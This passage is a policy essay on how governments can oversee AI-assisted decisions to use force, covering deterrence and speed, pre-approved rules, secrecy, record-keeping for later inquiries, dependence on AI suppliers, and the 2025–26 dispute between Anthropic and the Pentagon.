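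Haste can weaken deterrence too. Zatsepina (2025), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, thinks AI undermines an assumption deterrence theorists often make, that the threat of mutual destruction makes rational leaders cautious. Erskine and Miller summarise her concern as being that AI adds speed, opacity and bias. If the defender responded to every alarm within minutes, it might attack a rival that had no plans to take the island. A rival that expected to be attacked anyway would have less reason to hold back.

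### Deciding before the crisis

The best reply to the problem of speed is that a government can settle many rules and approvals before a crisis. Persi Paoli and Afina want oversight to cover a military AI system's whole life, from first concept to retirement, through policy, doctrine, procurement and training. A committee too slow to act during a crisis could still influence it through decisions the government made months earlier.

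Ashley Deeks, in her brief for Erskine's report, asks senior leaders to give clear instructions on whether domestic law allows them to delegate the use of force to autonomous systems, and under what standards. For example, a government could allow its underwater vehicles to follow a foreign vehicle but forbid them to fire warning shots at it. In Deeks's scenario, this rule would have prevented a fight between two rival systems, because one side's vehicles treated the other's warning shots as an attack.

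A cabinet that approves such instructions is making a conditional decision to use force. If it allows the vehicles to fire at anything that approaches within a certain distance, it has decided to fight whenever they detect something there, even by mistake. Ministers should therefore consider the approval as carefully as a decision to go to war. They should know the system's error rates, hear from someone who opposes the plan, and consider an alternative. They may instead treat the approval as a routine purchase, and an AI department would be well placed to warn them against doing so.

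Rules set in peacetime may not suit a crisis. Neil Renic argues in Erskine's report that highly optimised systems are brittle, as "just in time" supply chains were during the COVID-19 pandemic. He wants decisions on force to keep some slack, so that people can improvise when something happens that their software can't handle. A decision made in minutes has no slack, so a government would have to look for outdated rules beforehand. It could give each authorisation an expiry date and name an officer who can suspend it.

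### Opaque AI inside a secret government

Deeks calls the combination of opaque AI and official secrecy a "double black box", which is also the title of her 2025 book. The inner box is the software, whose users can't see how it produces its outputs. The outer box is the classified part of government, which the public and most legislators can't see into.

Government secrecy and the opacity of AI systems each make the other harder to overcome. Independent computer scientists might find the flaw in a warning system, but they have no security clearance. Legislators on an intelligence committee may have clearance but not know what to ask about training data. The officials who use the system have clearance and experience, but they may also be unable to explain its output. When people wrote the whole assessment, an overseer could at least question them about their reasoning.

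Better technical explanations would clarify only how the AI system works. Bianca Baggiarini of Deakin University, another contributor to Erskine's report, warns against pursuing them at the expense of social and political transparency. A government could explain clearly how its model weighs satellite images without explaining why it went to war.

An AI department could do a lot to help the government understand the AI systems it uses, because its technical members would have both clearance and expertise. They could explain a system's weaknesses to ministers and, if the law allowed, to a parliamentary committee. But secrecy laws would bind them too, so they couldn't share this information with the public.

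Suppliers may add to the secrecy. *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI* proposes a review body inside Google and would protect its deliberations under attorney–client privilege. If the body objected to a government contract, citizens might never learn why.

### Accountability when records are missing

Sarah Logan wants to hold leaders to account even when nobody can explain what the AI did. An abstract of her paper in Australian National University's *Discussing AI, Automated Systems, and the Future of War Seminar Series* attributes the problem to a lack of documents, since there are no minutes of how an AI reached a conclusion. By contrast, the Truman Library holds more than 500 documents on the decision to bomb Hiroshima.

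International criminal courts also have to judge events without complete records. At Nuremberg, prosecutors had the Nazi state's own files. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the United Nations created in 1993, often had to rely on other evidence, including DNA tests and satellite images that its judges were not trained to assess. Logan draws three lessons from how they dealt with it:

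- **Corroboration:** in the trial of the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić, shell casings, exhumed bodies and aerial photographs supported what survivors had said about mass executions. The judges valued the forensic evidence mainly because it agreed with other sources.
- **Contestability:** in the Popović case, defence experts attacked the method of DNA matching and the credentials of the people who had used it. The judges concluded that the challenge had only strengthened the case for the results.
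- **Authenticity:** the United States supplied satellite images of possible mass graves on condition that nobody discuss in court how it had made them. The tribunal admitted them because it trusted the source, and left it to the defence to show that they were unreliable. A separate tribunal for Lebanon rejected documents from WikiLeaks because it couldn't verify them.

An inquiry into a war could follow the same approach without explaining how the model worked. It would ask whether independent evidence supported the forecast, whether experts had a real chance to challenge it, and whether the surviving records were genuine. It could then judge whether ministers had been reasonable to rely on the forecast.

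An article in Responsible Statecraft on AI targeting is more pessimistic, arguing that commanders, lawyers and courts can't know or cross-examine the basis of an algorithm's output. Logan's examples partly answer this objection, since the judges didn't understand DNA matching either and relied on lawyers to cross-examine the experts. But laboratories can test DNA matching on samples from known people, and no one can test a forecast of war that way. An inquiry would therefore have to give more weight to corroboration than the tribunal did.

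Authenticity is the hardest of the three to transfer. The tribunal trusted the American government's evidence about other people's crimes, but an inquiry into a government's decision to go to war would rely on that government to vouch for records of its own conduct. Logan's approach works much better if someone outside the government holds a copy of those records from the start.

### What an AI department could preserve

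For every AI-assisted assessment that reached ministers, an AI department could keep:

- the exact version and settings of the model, with a working copy if the contract allows it;
- the instructions that officials gave the model and all its answers, including those they discarded;
- the data it used, with the time of each image or intercept;
- every change that people made to the text, with their names;
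- a list of who received the assessment and when;
- any objections, and the replies to them.

Discarded answers matter because an official could repeat a question until the model gave the answer the minister wanted, and a log of only the final answer would not show this.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* also proposes logging which of the system's rules applied, when people intervened and what happened afterwards. SC Media recommends making each claim in an analysis traceable to its sources, the steps of reasoning and the human judgements behind it, and ensuring that the records survive changes of software and staff. This matters for decisions on war because an inquiry may begin years after the supplier has retired the model.

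To guard against tampering, the department could calculate a hash of each file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. It could send the hash to an inspector-general the same day. The hash would reveal none of the secret contents, but a later inquiry could use it to check that nobody had changed the file. The hash couldn't show that the file was complete, and no log would include informal conversations between ministers.

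These records would make it much easier to investigate a war afterwards, but would do little to help citizens decide beforehand whether to support it.

### The companies underneath

The department could keep few of these records without the supplier's help. In *Architectures of AI*, Hammond-Errey (2026) argues that governments depend on technology companies for much more than the models. AI needs data, connectivity, energy, computing power and skilled staff, which she calls the "architectures of AI", and a few companies dominate them. She cites an estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70 per cent of the world's cloud market. Undersea cables carry up to 99 per cent of internet traffic, and large technology companies increasingly build their own.

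Smaller countries have few alternatives to relying on AI suppliers. Australia had 0.88 per cent of the world's computing capacity in a November 2022 ranking of supercomputers. In July 2024 its government announced an A$2 billion partnership with Amazon to build a cloud for top-secret military and intelligence data.

Hammond-Errey thinks that when a state is deciding whether to use force, companies could use this position to coerce it by threatening to withdraw a service, influence its policy through advice and lobbying, or reward it with valuable technology. The same companies run many of the platforms where citizens read about a possible war, so they may also affect how much public support a government has.

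Her examples show how much power these companies have, but not that the companies have changed a decision to start a war. Ukraine's armed forces relied on SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which had disruptions at important moments, but Ukraine was already fighting an invasion. In May 2025, after the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Microsoft blocked his official email account. Microsoft has said it never suspended its services to the court itself.

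In Khan's case, the pressure began with the American government. Chatham House argues more generally that accounts of technology companies' power overlook how far states still shape what those companies can do. American export controls, for example, affect where companies build factories and develop advanced chips. A country such as Australia therefore depends on the American government as well as on Amazon. If it were considering a military operation that the United States opposed, it would have to ask whether either might cut off its software.

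### Six kinds of control

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, a paper from spring 2026, offers a way to assess how dependent a government has become on AI suppliers. It defines decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep authoritative control over six elements of a decision that AI supports. The questions in the last column of the table apply these elements to a system that warns of invasion.

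| Element | What the state controls | A question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | Can the forecast justify an air strike, or only a reconnaissance flight? |
| Routing | Which models and reviewers handle a task | Does a second team also assess the threat? |
| Version | When the model changes, and whether the state can restore the old one | Did the supplier update the model last week? |
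| Constraints | What the model refuses to do, and when a case goes to a higher level | Who decided that it won't discuss nuclear forces? |
| Audit | Logs, sources and explanations | Can officials read the logs without asking the supplier? |
| Action | Final approval | Can anything happen before a minister agrees? |

AI suppliers can weaken human control through ordinary business decisions, such as building restrictions into a model, updating it, withdrawing it, or keeping its workings secret. Officials may also get so used to a convenient product that they adapt their procedures to its limits.

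The paper proposes that the state own the system around the models, including the logs, rules and approvals, and treat each model as a replaceable part. It suggests that buyers check whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. The argument is conceptual and promotes the authors' own design, parts of which they keep confidential.

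Replacing a model is also difficult because two models can give opposite advice on the same facts, as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did in Touchent's board game. Any backup would need its own tests and record of false alarms before a crisis.

More state control over AI doesn't necessarily mean more restraint. If a model refuses to help plan an unlawful attack, a government with full control over the model's constraints could remove the refusal. Whether a supplier should be able to prevent this became a public dispute in 2026.

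### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic announced an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes of advanced AI for the US Department of Defense. The company insisted on safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. These safeguards conflicted with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand for contracts that allowed "any lawful use".

Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons without a person, and that AI enabled surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, but that a company shouldn't dictate terms to the military. Ramos recounts in *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI* that the department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The Pentagon was using Claude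 in the war with Iran at the time, and it later opened its most highly classified networks to eight AI vendors instead of one.

Both sides had a reasonable argument. Voters can remove a government but not a company's executives, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work during an operation. But a government that interprets the law for itself, in secret, may face few other checks. A supplier's refusal can at least make it explain itself. Ramos concludes that democracies need institutions to oversee powerful technologies, so that companies' profit motives aren't the only influence on them. The Belfer Center observes that national security increasingly depends on technology companies' ethical standards and business decisions.

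Neither of Anthropic's restrictions concerned advice on whether to go to war. A government could have accepted both and still used Claude to forecast an invasion. The dispute is more relevant to continuity of service, which a customer's decision can disrupt as easily as a supplier's. If a cabinet's warning system had depended on Claude, a dispute about surveillance could have forced officials to replace it during a crisis.

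Having eight vendors makes the Pentagon less vulnerable to any one of them, but it also makes each vendor's refusal less effective, since the military can turn to another. This protection may be weaker if several vendors rent computing power from the same cloud company.

### What a department could do about suppliers

An AI department could do less about dependence on suppliers than about speed or secrecy. A government can decide on its own to approve systems in advance and keep better records, but most governments can't build their own leading models, chips and data centres. The department could improve contracts by requiring notice of updates, access to logs and the right to keep using an older version for a fixed period. A small country might lack the bargaining power to get even these terms.

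Otherwise, the department could mainly report on the government's dependence on suppliers. Hammond-Errey recommends that governments map the infrastructure they rely on, forecast their dependence two to five years ahead, and appoint independent technical advisers with security clearance. An AI department could do the mapping and employ the advisers. It could then tell the cabinet which warnings would stop if a particular company or its home government withdrew support.

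An exercise would make such a report harder to ignore. Halfway through a simulated crisis, the organisers could switch off the main supplier's model without warning and ask the analysts for a new assessment within six hours. If the analysts couldn't produce one, the ministers taking part would know they had no independent assessment to fall back on and no practical way to reject the software's advice.
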